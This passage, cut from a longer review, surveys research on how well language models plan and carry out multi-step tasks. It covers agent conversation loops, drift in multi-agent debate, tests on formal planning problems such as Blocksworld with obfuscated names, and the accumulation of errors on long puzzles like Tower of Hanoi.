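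Li and colleagues dealt with these problems in the prompt. They told the assistant to begin each reply with a specific solution and end it by requesting the next instruction, and they gave the user a fixed phrase for declaring the task done. The software also capped every conversation at 40 messages. They did not report how often each failure occurred with and without these instructions, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

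People preferred the pair's answers to a single reply from GPT-3.5 Turbo in 76% of 453 votes, and preferred the single reply in 10%. But GPT-4, a stronger model, had summarised the pair's conversation into a final answer and had no part in the single reply, so some of the advantage may come from GPT-4.

The farewell loop appeared again in *MARG* (2024), which describes a group of agents that review scientific papers. The lead agent thanked the others for their feedback, they replied "you're welcome", and it thanked them again, often after the work was complete. The developers added a check for duplicate messages and a reminder about how to send messages.

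These loops are poor evidence that models can't plan. If the task is finished and the software keeps prompting for another message, the model has nothing useful left to write. These agents could stop only if the software gave them a way to. The flake replies are better evidence, because the task was still unfinished when the models gave them.

### Debates that drift

Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025), in *Stay Focused*, measured what happens when discussion goes on too long. Three copies of Llama 3.1 70B, each with a different expert persona, discussed a problem for seven turns and voted on an answer after each. The problems came from ten collections, including translation, summarising, ethics and science questions. Becker and colleagues scored each turn by how much it changed the quality of the answer:

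FOCUSᵣ = M(ŷ⁽ʳ⁾, y) − M(ŷ⁽ʳ⁻¹⁾, y)

Here ŷ⁽ʳ⁾ is the group's answer after turn r, y is the correct answer, and M is a score from 0 to 1. The debate has drifted if these changes add up to less than zero over several turns. It recovers if the answer later returns to at least its earlier quality.

Drift affected 7% to 21% of debates on most tasks with definite answers, but 75% to 89% of those on paraphrasing, summarising and translation, where agents kept making small changes to the wording. Drifting debates recovered least often in translation (9%) and most often on ethics questions (45%).

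Eight human experts then looked at excerpts from 170 drifting debates. The most common problem was lack of progress, which included repetition and circular discussion and appeared in 60 debates (35%). Unhelpful feedback appeared in 45 and lack of clarity in 43. The experts looked only at debates that had gone wrong, so the 35% isn't a rate of stalling for debates in general. The score can fall only if the answer changes, so repetition alone can't lower it. Becker and colleagues think that agents with nothing new to add start suggesting small edits that make the answer worse.

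The set-up probably encouraged this. In 99% of cases the agents first agreed within two turns, yet the software kept them talking for seven. Each agent could also see only the previous turn and the current answer, so it couldn't tell if someone had made the same point three turns earlier. The early agreement may itself be a weakness. Knop, Hendriks and Sturm (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collaboration*, compared groups of model agents with human groups and found that when an agent asked its peers for their opinions, the group quickly agreed, without the critical discussion that people usually have first.

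On one collection of exam questions, an average of 49 out of 373 debates drifted. Regenerating the drifting turn once reduced this to about 36, and adding an adviser agent that pointed out common errors reduced it to about 40. At least some drift therefore comes from chance in a particular reply. But the software used the correct answers to decide when to step in, and these are not available in real use. When a model was given the job of spotting drift, only 15% of its alarms were correct.

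### Where conversations end when there is no task

In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes its tests of the model, Anthropic reported that free conversations between two copies usually ended the same way. According to Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, more than 90% of the conversations moved from philosophical discussion to mutual gratitude and then to messages made of symbols and very few words. Anthropic called this pattern a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. In a sample quoted in *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, the copies exchange the word "Namaste" and stage directions for silence.

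Anthropic ran a larger comparison of Claude models for the April 2026 system card of Claude Mythos Preview, with 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model. According to a summary of that test, *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, the bliss state accounted for 32% of endings with Opus 4.1 and disappeared in the 4.5 models and later ones. Instead, conversations shrank to single emojis in 57% of cases with Opus 4.6 and 66% with Sonnet 4.6. Mythos Preview mostly stayed coherent, but 55% of its conversations ended with the two copies talking in circles about being unable to finish. They were right that they couldn't, because saying goodbye didn't end the session, as in the farewell loops.

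Other models besides Claude also have characteristic endings. Ko and Geiping had models debate 20 controversial topics, usually for 20 turns, and converted each reply into 384 coordinates that put replies with similar meanings close together. Debates between copies of the same model started out alike and moved into regions specific to that model. This also happened without the roles of supporter and opponent. Of the models compared, Claude Haiku 4.5 commented most on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do the same. When paired with other models, Haiku moved on average 27% of the way towards its partner's usual end region, while GPT-4.1 nano moved 67% of the way.

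All these models produce text one token at a time, so that alone can't explain why one ends in emojis and another in talk about endings. Differences in training are a more likely reason, although developers change other things between models too. One explanation that Ko and Geiping cite is that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's tone, and this builds up over many turns. These conversations show that models can get stuck in a repetitive pattern without a human causing it, but they don't show a failure to move a task forward, because Anthropic's opening message told the models they could act freely and set no task.

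### Knowing what should happen next

A model might fail to move a story forward because it has no idea where the story should go, or because it has an idea and doesn't write it. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enhanced Immersion and Agency for LLM-based Interactive Drama*, provide some evidence for the second explanation. They had models continue 50 story openings and counted how many stories used each of three narrative techniques. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4o used suspense in 6 stories, a twist in 3 and a non-linear order in none. Qwen2.5-72B did about the same.

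They then told GPT-4o which techniques to use. For each draft, the software picked a basic situation, such as revenge or a reunion, and three of six techniques. A second model checked whether the draft used the techniques, and GPT-4o revised it. After three drafts, other models voted for the best one, which GPT-4o expanded. Suspense now appeared in 21 of the 50 stories, a twist in 37 and a non-linear order in 14.

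The instruction "include a twist" doesn't specify the twist, so GPT-4o still had to invent one, and the result is fair evidence of a shortfall in prompting. But the first drafts often failed to use all the requested techniques well, so naming them only partly fixed the problem. The counts also don't measure how good the twists were. Wu and colleagues suspect that post-training puts too little weight on storytelling craft. Researchers could test this more directly by training models on plot, for example by having them predict a book's next chapter.

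A model pushed to change the story can also change it too much. Wu and colleagues let the model playing the characters revise the upcoming plot every few exchanges to suit the player. The model tended to make too many changes and bring in unrelated events, so they let it alter or add only one event per revision.

A more direct test would ask the model, partway through a story, what should happen next, and then check whether it happens in the following turns. In a second version, a human writer would supply the next event. If the story still did not move forward, a lack of ideas could not be the reason. Huang and colleagues' software already records some of the data the first version needs, because its planning step sometimes writes down where the story should go, and the software logs this separately from the scene that follows.

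## Tests on formal planning problems

Researchers in automated planning, a branch of AI older than language models, test systems on problems with exact rules. A program can check every step of an answer, whereas people can disagree about whether a story has moved forward. These tests produced the best-known evidence that language models can't plan, and later some of the strongest evidence that they can.

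A classical planning problem consists of objects, the facts that are true at the start, a goal (the facts that must be true at the end) and actions. Every action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. Researchers usually write these problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A domain is a set of such actions and rules, and researchers can use it to write any number of problems.

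### A three-block problem

The most common domain in this research is Blocksworld, in which a hand uses four types of action to rearrange towers of blocks, one block at a time.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is on the table with nothing on top, and the hand is empty | The hand holds X |
| Put down X | The hand holds X | X is on the table, and the hand is empty |
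| Stack X on Y | The hand holds X, and Y has nothing on top | X is on Y, and the hand is empty |
| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y with nothing on top, and the hand is empty | The hand holds X, and Y has nothing on top |

*How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal, 2025) works through a problem with three blocks. C is on A, A and B are on the table, and the goal is to have B on C. Two actions are enough, picking up B and then stacking it on C. Gemma 4 26B, a small open model from Google, proposed picking up C, stacking it on A, stacking B on C and stacking A on B. The plan includes a necessary step, but its first action is impossible because "pick up" works only on a block that is on the table.

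Obfuscation renames the parts of a problem without changing the problem itself. In this invented version, the blocks become k1, k2 and k3, and nonsense words replace the names of the facts and actions.

| | Ordinary names | Obfuscated names |
|---|---|---|
| Start | C on A; A and B on the table; nothing on B or C; hand empty | dax k3 k1; wug k1; wug k2; mip k2; mip k3; zorn |
| Goal | B on C | dax k2 k3 |
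| First action | Pick up B | blick k2 (needs wug k2, mip k2 and zorn; makes fep k2 true and those three false) |
| Second action | Stack B on C | tove k2 k3 (needs fep k2 and mip k3; makes those two false, and dax k2 k3, mip k2 and zorn true) |

A person can solve the ordinary version by picturing the blocks. With the obfuscated names, they would have to look up what each action requires and keep a list of which facts are currently true. A classical planner, a program that searches through possible sequences of actions, does the same work in both cases because it doesn't use the meanings of the words.

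### Valid plans and shortest plans

A plan validator is a program that checks a plan by simulating it. The usual one, VAL, starts from the initial facts, checks that each action's preconditions hold before applying the action's effects, and then checks whether the goal has been met. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues explain that if a plan fails, VAL reports the first invalid step and its unmet preconditions.

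VAL accepts any plan that works, because it doesn't compare the plan with a model answer. In the three-block problem, the hand could lift C off A, put it back, and then move B. That plan is valid, but it uses four actions when two would be enough.

A high score in Blocksworld is weaker evidence of planning ability when any valid plan counts than when the plan must be the shortest. Putting every block on the table and then building the required towers from the bottom up always produces a valid plan. This takes careful tracking but no search among alternatives. Finding the shortest plan can be much harder, because the order in which blocks move may matter.

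### PlanBench and the collapse under new names

In the summer of 2022, the planning researcher Subbarao Kambhampati and his colleagues at Arizona State University began testing GPT-3 on domains like those in the International Planning Competition. They developed this work into PlanBench, a collection of planning tests published in 2023.

Kambhampati summarised the early results in a 2023 column for Communications of the ACM. Accuracy rose from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but GPT-4 solved only 30% of the Blocksworld problems and a smaller share in other domains. When his group obfuscated the names of actions and objects, GPT-4's success rate collapsed. He concluded that GPT-4 could not produce workable plans by itself.

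OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, did better. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues reviewed the follow-up work and report that reasoning models improved markedly on PlanBench-style problems but remained unreliable when the problems were larger or had obfuscated names.

*Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) reports uneven gains. Across five domains, o1 solved 63% of the problems, compared with 58% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without its reasoning mode and 42% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. o1 solved every problem in two domains and 29% in a third, where the two Claude models solved none. In a fourth domain, all three models solved only 5%. o1 took an average of 141 seconds per plan, about ten times as long as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

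### Kambhampati's case for outside verifiers

Kambhampati's explanation was that language models do "approximate retrieval", producing something close to the plans in their training text without working out whether the actions fit together. He saw nothing in the models' training that would give them a method of search, which planning often requires. He compared a model's correct answers to a job candidate's explanation of why manhole covers are round. The first candidate asked this had to reason, but a good answer today mostly shows that the candidate has practised interview questions.

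He also offered an explanation for why so many people thought the models could plan. Planning takes knowledge of the available actions and the ability to assemble them so that they don't interfere with each other. Models are good at supplying the knowledge. A model's wedding plan can look complete because nobody tries to execute it exactly as written.

On this view, the obvious remedies don't teach a model to plan. Further training on solved problems gives it more to retrieve. A person who keeps prompting until the plan is right may be steering it with hints, as people unknowingly did with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. Asking the model to criticise its own plan assumes that it checks plans better than it writes them. Computer programs can often check a solution more easily than they can find one, but Kambhampati saw no reason to expect this of a model that was only retrieving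 guesses.

He proposed a division of labour called LLM-Modulo, in which the model suggests a plan, an outside verifier checks it, and any errors go back to the model until a plan passes. The model can also help write down the rules of a domain, which people then correct and give to a classical planner. The verifier guarantees that an accepted plan follows the stated rules, but the model may never produce one that passes.

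The collapse in GPT-4's performance when the names in the problems were changed was good evidence about its ability to plan. The argument about training is less convincing, because no success after training could count against it. A fairer test is whether a model can solve new problems with obfuscated names.

### Frontier models against competition planners

The most demanding version of that test is in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), since expanded to include Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model. Corrêa and colleagues wrote 45 new tasks for each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition, 360 in total. Their Blocksworld problems have between 5 and 477 blocks, and some take more than 1,000 steps, while PlanBench's have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps.

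Each model received the rules and the task in PDDL, worked examples from two other domains, and a checklist of common errors. It had one attempt and no tools, so it couldn't write and run a search program as Claude did for Sotala's sliding puzzle. VAL checked every plan. The researchers also ran three classical planners, with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. The strongest was Scorpion Maidu, which won one track of the 2023 competition.

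| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, obfuscated | GPT-5 | GPT-5, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld: rearrange towers | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack: make and serve sandwiches, with allergies | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile: robots paint a pattern | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic: run a lift | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers: coordinate planetary vehicles | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
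| Sokoban: push boxes onto targets | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner: collect spanners and tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport: deliver packages | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| Total (360 tasks) | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 tasks is too small to mean much when each model had one attempt. Still, the model was competitive with a program built for planning and beat all three planners on total score. Several plans had more than 200 steps, and one that GPT-5 wrote for the lift domain had 1,729.

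Results differed widely between domains. The models did best where the same pattern of actions repeats, as in making sandwiches or tightening nuts. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only about half as many Rovers tasks as Scorpion Maidu, and it also solved fewer tasks in Sokoban and the lift domain. Sokoban allows pushing but not pulling, so one careless push can leave a box stuck in a corner. The lift result is clearer evidence of a weakness, because all three classical planners solved every task in that domain.

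The planners are also cheaper to run. They use a single processor core and often finish within seconds, while DeepSeek R1, one of the language models in the comparison, needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on specialised chips. A company that has already written its problem in PDDL would normally have no reason to give it to a language model.

For the obfuscated version, Corrêa and colleagues replaced the names of all actions, facts and objects with random strings.

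| Model | Solved with ordinary names | Solved when obfuscated | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |

When the names in the tasks were obfuscated, GPT-4.1's performance collapsed, as that of earlier models had, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's hardly fell. Gemini used many more reasoning tokens on the obfuscated tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536, so the original names evidently still helped it.

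A model could also get around the disguise by recognising the underlying problem. In its visible reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro regularly identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport. For example, it could identify Sokoban from a grid and a rule about pushing. It never named the other four domains.

Gemini solved seven fewer tasks in the four domains it didn't name (down from 141 to 134) and seven fewer in the four it did (down from 104 to 97). If its success depended on recognising the domains, it should have lost many more tasks in the ones it didn't name. However, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, point out that Google's public interface shows only a summary of Gemini's reasoning. The model might have recognised a domain without the summary mentioning it.

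Corrêa and colleagues attribute the improvement from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 mainly to OpenAI's training for problems that require reasoning. If they are right, and if reasoning models count as the same design as earlier models, the earlier failures seem to come from insufficient training rather than the models' design. But OpenAI probably changed other things between the two models, so the comparison doesn't show how much the training contributed.

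### Why another model still fell

A result from October 2026 looks much worse for language models. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) took 40 Blocksworld problems and replaced a growing share of the action and fact names with meaningless ones. This left the structure of each problem and the length of its shortest plan unchanged.

| Share of names replaced | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
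|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid plans | 67.5% | 62.5% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 40.0% |

The model always produced a plan, but more of its actions were malformed or impossible. Each problem was compared with itself, so harder problems can't explain the fall in performance.

Debnath and colleagues tested only Qwen 2.5-72B, an open, non-reasoning model from 2024. They did not test frontier models and make no claims about them. Their problems were small, with two to eight blocks, and each could be solved in ten steps or fewer. Qwen's performance fell by 41% in relative terms, the same as DeepSeek R1's on much harder tasks.

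The age and type of the model therefore probably explain most of the difference from Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the limit on answer length may explain some of it. Qwen had at most 2,048 tokens for its reasoning and plan together, while Gemini could use more than thirty times as many for reasoning alone. Looking up unfamiliar names uses tokens, so a tight limit would hurt most on the obfuscated problems. Running Qwen with a higher limit on these 40 problems would separate the two causes, but nobody has done this.

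The size of the effect is also uncertain. In another part of the study, Qwen 2.5-72B solved 30% of ordinary Blocksworld problems and 35% of obfuscated ones, while the smaller Qwen 2.5-14B solved 40% of the ordinary problems and none of the obfuscated ones. This comparison is weaker because the ordinary and obfuscated problems were separate sets. Debnath and colleagues say they can't explain the pattern.

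### Results from later models

La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues built a system close to the one Kambhampati recommended (*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, 2025). A language model translates a written request into PDDL, a classical planner finds the plan, and the model repairs the PDDL if the planner or validator reports an error. An updated version of the study uses PlanBench to compare this system with the same models working alone.

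GPT-5.4 alone solved 33% of the obfuscated Blocksworld problems and 7% of those in an obfuscated delivery domain. With an outside planner, it solved every problem in both domains. Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% of the problems in each domain on its own, and the planner made no real difference.

GPT-5.4's low scores are strange, because it also solved only 49% of the delivery problems with ordinary names. On the four PlanBench sets, it averaged 28%, while GPT-5-mini, a smaller and older model, averaged 77%. GPT-5.4's settings, such as how much it could reason before answering, seem a more likely cause than an inability to plan.

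The grading was also looser than in the competition study. GPT-5-mini judged whether each plan matched an answer key, and when La Malfa and colleagues had it grade GPT-5.4's answers three times, the scores for obfuscated Blocksworld varied by six percentage points. That error is far too small to explain the gap between 33% and 100%.

The October 2026 version of the study by Armony and colleagues covers the newest models in these tests, with plans collected between June and September. Where they produced a usable plan, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 6 Sol solved all or nearly all of the three-block problems. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 55% of the larger Blocksworld problems but only 14% of the delivery problems, while GPT 6 Sol solved 44% and 25%. Armony and colleagues conclude that language models remain much less reliable than classical planners.

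Averages like these combine results from four kinds of prompt, and scores varied widely between them. On the larger Blocksworld problems, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90% both when the problem was written in PDDL and when an English prompt asked it to track the situation after each step. It scored zero on the other two English prompts, one with an example and one without.

Weak prompts could produce that pattern, but a jump from zero to 90% looks more like an error in the prompts or in the program that read the answers. Nearly all the plans from the two failing prompts broke a rule at the first action, even though the same model had solved the three-block problems perfectly with the same kinds of prompt.

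Missing data makes the averages even harder to interpret. Of the 16,000 answers they planned to collect, the researchers discarded 5,479 that never arrived, timed out or could not be turned into a plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 34% on problems with three blocks, although it had solved 34 of 45 mostly far larger problems in tests by Corrêa and colleagues. These results show that a current model can fail badly under an unsuitable set-up, but they give little evidence of the most it can do.

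### Whether models find the shortest plan

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan. In April 2026, Bohnet and colleagues looked at how efficient the plans were, using Gemini 3 Pro and Blocksworld problems with a known shortest length. In most of them, each block needed for the new tower started in a different old tower. The shortest plan then has this many actions:

C = Σ 2·depth(b) + 2(n − 1)

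Here depth(b) is the number of blocks on top of goal block b, and n is the number of goal blocks. Each covering block takes two actions, one to unstack it and one to put it down. Each goal block after the first takes two more, one to pick it up and one to stack it. In the smallest mixed problem, one goal block lay under seven others and the other under three, which gives 14 + 6 + 2 = 22 actions, and Gemini found a plan of that length.

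Bohnet and colleagues also rewrote the problems as graphs, replacing the blocks and towers with numbered nodes on branches. The structure was the same, but the wording no longer suggested physical objects.

| Type of problem | Problems | Valid plans | Shortest possible | Valid plans in graph form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly tall towers, one goal block | 48 | 13 | 13 | 14 |
| More towers, one goal block in each | 43 | 14 | 9 | 13 |
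| Height, number of towers and goal blocks all increase | 33 | 16 | 16 | 14 |
| Two goal blocks in each tower | 50 | 18 | 5 | – |

The main text gives a success rate of about 58% for the second and fourth types, but the detailed counts work out to 33% and 36%. By either measure, Gemini often failed outright as the problems grew. When it succeeded on the first three types, its plan was usually the shortest possible, and rewriting the problems as graphs made little difference to how many it solved.

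For successful plans, Gemini's reasoning grew steadily, by about 47 tokens for each step of the shortest plan. Summaries of the reasoning also showed the model listing the blocks above each goal block and dealing with them in order. Bohnet and colleagues take this as evidence that the model carries out a procedure step by step.

This procedure gives the shortest plan when every goal block is in its own tower. The fourth type of problem lacks that arrangement, and a good plan has to alternate between towers. Gemini still wrote valid plans, but they were typically 25–35% longer than necessary. With eight towers, for instance, it used 110 steps where 84 were enough. It seems to have applied the same procedure without searching for a shorter plan.

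Bohnet and colleagues report that Gemini beat the classical planners, but they allowed the planners only 60 seconds per problem. LAMA, the faster planner, solved seven of the 33 mixed problems in that time and found the 84-step plan. Corrêa and colleagues say that, in general, classical planners still have a decisive advantage in finding the shortest plans.

### What new names reveal about abstract planning

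A fall like Qwen's can have more than one cause, but success on new, obfuscated problems with checked plans has fewer alternative explanations. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 134 such problems in domains it never named. This is strong evidence that it can work from stated rules, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that models of this design cannot plan at all.

They don't rule out more abstract retrieval. A model may have learned a general method for clearing obstacles or dividing up deliveries, then applied it to objects with random names. People solve many planning problems this way, and it still requires working out which action is possible next. But such methods would not cover every problem. We might expect the excess steps on interleaved towers and the low scores in Rovers if the model's methods suit some problem structures better than others.

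The evidence supports Kambhampati's practical advice better than his explanation. A model that solves 231 of 360 tasks still fails on 129, and it may present an invalid plan as confidently as a valid one. When the rules are exact and a wrong action would have serious consequences, a validator catches these failures with little effort.

### What a complete description leaves out

Whoever writes a PDDL problem makes most of the decisions before the model sees it. To write the museum heist in this form, they would have to specify the ways in, where the vault code is, what each thief can do and what counts as success. The user in the stalled heist wanted the model to decide these things. The test also requires the model to output only a plan, so it has no natural place to end with a question or offer four alternatives.

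Ordinary requests leave gaps that the model has to fill, and a reasonable guess may differ from what the user meant. La Malfa and colleagues found this in a trip-planning test that asks for a set number of days in each city. The answer key counts a travel day towards both cities, but GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini counted it only towards the city of departure. The test marked their trips wrong because of this difference in counting.

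Most tests also include only problems that have a solution. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues added impossible ones, such as a delivery to a city with no truck. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each had to write a full plan or declare that none existed. They recognised only 22 of 240 impossible cases, and 13 of those came from a single task in which a robot could never pick anything up. They wrongly gave up once in 1,440 attempts at solvable tasks, which included some where they acted step by step. None of the four is a reasoning model, but in earlier research the reasoning model o1-preview recognised only 27% of impossible Blocksworld problems. An agent that fails to recognise an impossible task could keep working on it instead of reporting the problem.

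In a classical problem, the model also knows every relevant fact at the start, each action has exactly the stated effect, and nobody else interferes. A complete plan can therefore be written in advance, with no need to gather more information or revise it later. An agent organising the dinner for forty has to find out which venues are free, and may need a different plan if the chosen venue cancels.

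## Tests of carrying out a plan over many steps

A plan fails the formal tests whether the model chose the wrong actions or lost track of the situation partway through. To tell these failures apart, researchers have put the method for solving the task in the prompt, kept track of the situation for the model, or chosen tasks that require almost no decisions.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps. It then gets n steps right in a row with probability pⁿ. The length it completes half the time is the n for which pⁿ = 0.5:

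n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 69 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 99% |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. A rise in accuracy from 99% to 99.9% per step adds 0.9 percentage points to the score on a single-step test, but it lets a model complete tasks ten times as long.

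The formula assumes that every step carries the same risk, one error doesn't make another more likely, and any error ruins the task. In practice, some steps are much harder than others, and a mistake left in the text can lead to more mistakes. An agent that sees the results of its actions can also recover from some errors, such as a thief's wrong turn, though not from others, such as setting off the alarm.

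In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. He changed his mind in February 2026, explaining in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that a new analysis by Gus Hamilton had found that every agent's failure rate falls as a task goes on. The constant rate had therefore overestimated agents' reliability on short tasks and underestimated it on very long ones.

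Errors don't follow pⁿ even on repetitive work such as adding long numbers or reversing lists. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, suggest that small inaccuracies in how the network looks up earlier tokens build up until they cross a threshold. Their formula for the accuracy a on a task of length c is

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

where Γ is the gamma function and γ is its incomplete version. It gives the probability that q random errors, whose typical size grows in proportion to c, stay below the threshold when combined. The number q roughly counts the wrong tokens that compete with the right one, and r is a noise rate. Accuracy stays near 100% on short tasks and then drops, which can look like a sudden breakdown in reasoning even though nothing about the process has changed. Raju and Netrapalli sent about 200,000 prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5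 Pro and DeepSeek R1. The formula fitted most of the results well but failed completely in one case.

### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models fail on puzzles above a certain size. They used four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
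|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers along a line with one empty space, without moving any backwards | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across, never leaving an actor with another agent unless their own is there | 11 for three pairs |
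| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks | Depends on the arrangement |

In the well-known method for solving Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, the solver moves the top seven to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the target peg, and then moves the seven on top of it. The solver moves the seven the same way, and so on down to a single disk. Someone who knows this method doesn't have to search for moves, but must keep track of 255 of them.

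Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, V3. The non-reasoning versions did as well or better on small puzzles, and the reasoning versions did better on medium ones. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to nearly zero. In Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near the point of collapse, they wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their 64,000-token limit.

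The researchers then put the full algorithm in the prompt for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. The models failed at about the same puzzle sizes as before. The algorithm should have helped if the models were struggling to find a method, so the result suggests that they struggled to carry it out.

However, even early moves were more likely to be wrong in the eight-disk puzzle than in the five-disk one. With eight disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made its first wrong move at around move 40. At that error rate, it would have finished the 31-move puzzle with five disks only about half the time, but it solved that puzzle almost every time.

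Claude's failure on River Crossing looks more like a failure of planning. It went wrong after about four moves of an 11-move solution, too early for small errors to have added up. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that solutions to River Crossing are rarer on the web than solutions to Tower of Hanoi. If so, Claude may have done better on Tower of Hanoi partly because its training data included the answers.

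### Objections and reruns

The most widely discussed reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), most of which Claude Opus wrote. Lawsen pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three. Shojaee and colleagues had counted such cases as failures.

Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of tokens. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 disks but not 13. One model had stopped listing moves "to avoid making this too long". When he instead asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials. These models evidently knew the method, but the test gives little evidence of whether they could carry it out themselves, because the computer running the program makes the 32,767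 moves.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. The collapse at seven or eight disks remained, and Lawsen's corrected estimate also puts it well before the token limit. He suggests that models stop because they misjudge how many tokens they have left. That could explain a short answer, but not an error at move 40. Randomness in choosing tokens was not the main cause either, since DeepSeek R1 did slightly worse on Tower of Hanoi with it switched off.

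*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the output-limit objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, starting each new request from the position it had reached. The model still failed the Tower of Hanoi with about eight or more disks. On solvable River Crossing problems, it succeeded with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. The difficulty there was finding a working sequence, since the model solved much longer crossings easily.

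Tracking the position for the model didn't necessarily help either. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 solve Tower of Hanoi one move at a time. After each move, the software showed the model the new position and the full history. Both models' performance collapsed on smaller puzzles than when they wrote the whole solution at once, and both got stuck in loops. Su and colleagues suggest that a model writing the whole solution can draw on one it has memorised. They ran each setting only once, but the result is hard to explain by poor position tracking alone.

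*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. The system calls the model separately for each move, discards suspicious answers and accepts a move once it leads its nearest rival by a set number of votes.

Voting removes errors that vary from one attempt to the next, but it can't remove a mistake that the model makes most of the time. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found both kinds of error after giving models the winning strategy. OpenAI's o4-mini got each Tower of Hanoi move wrong in at most 8% of attempts, with up to 12 disks. In Checker Jumping, it rarely got most moves wrong, but it got a few wrong more than half the time, and on those moves more votes only confirmed the wrong answer.

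Pushkin and Abbé then had the model predict eight moves ahead whenever its votes disagreed, so that a wrong move could be detected from problems later in the sequence. With 13 checkers of each colour, which takes 195 moves, o4-mini's success rate rose from zero with voting alone to 76%. With 17 of each colour, GPT-5.2's rose from zero to 80%. Different models found different moves hard, so the puzzle alone can't explain the difficulty.

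### Execution with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues designed a test that requires almost no planning. They gave the model the knowledge it needed in a dictionary that assigns a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of a list of five-letter words. The prompt also supplied the plan by naming one or more words on every turn, so the model only had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. If "chair" is 40 and "river" is −15, the total is 40 after "chair" and 25 after "river".

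The researchers first tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, which have between 4 and 32 billion parameters, without letting them write out their reasoning. All but the smallest almost always got the first step right, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Larger models went more turns without a mistake, even when the smaller ones had no trouble with a single step.

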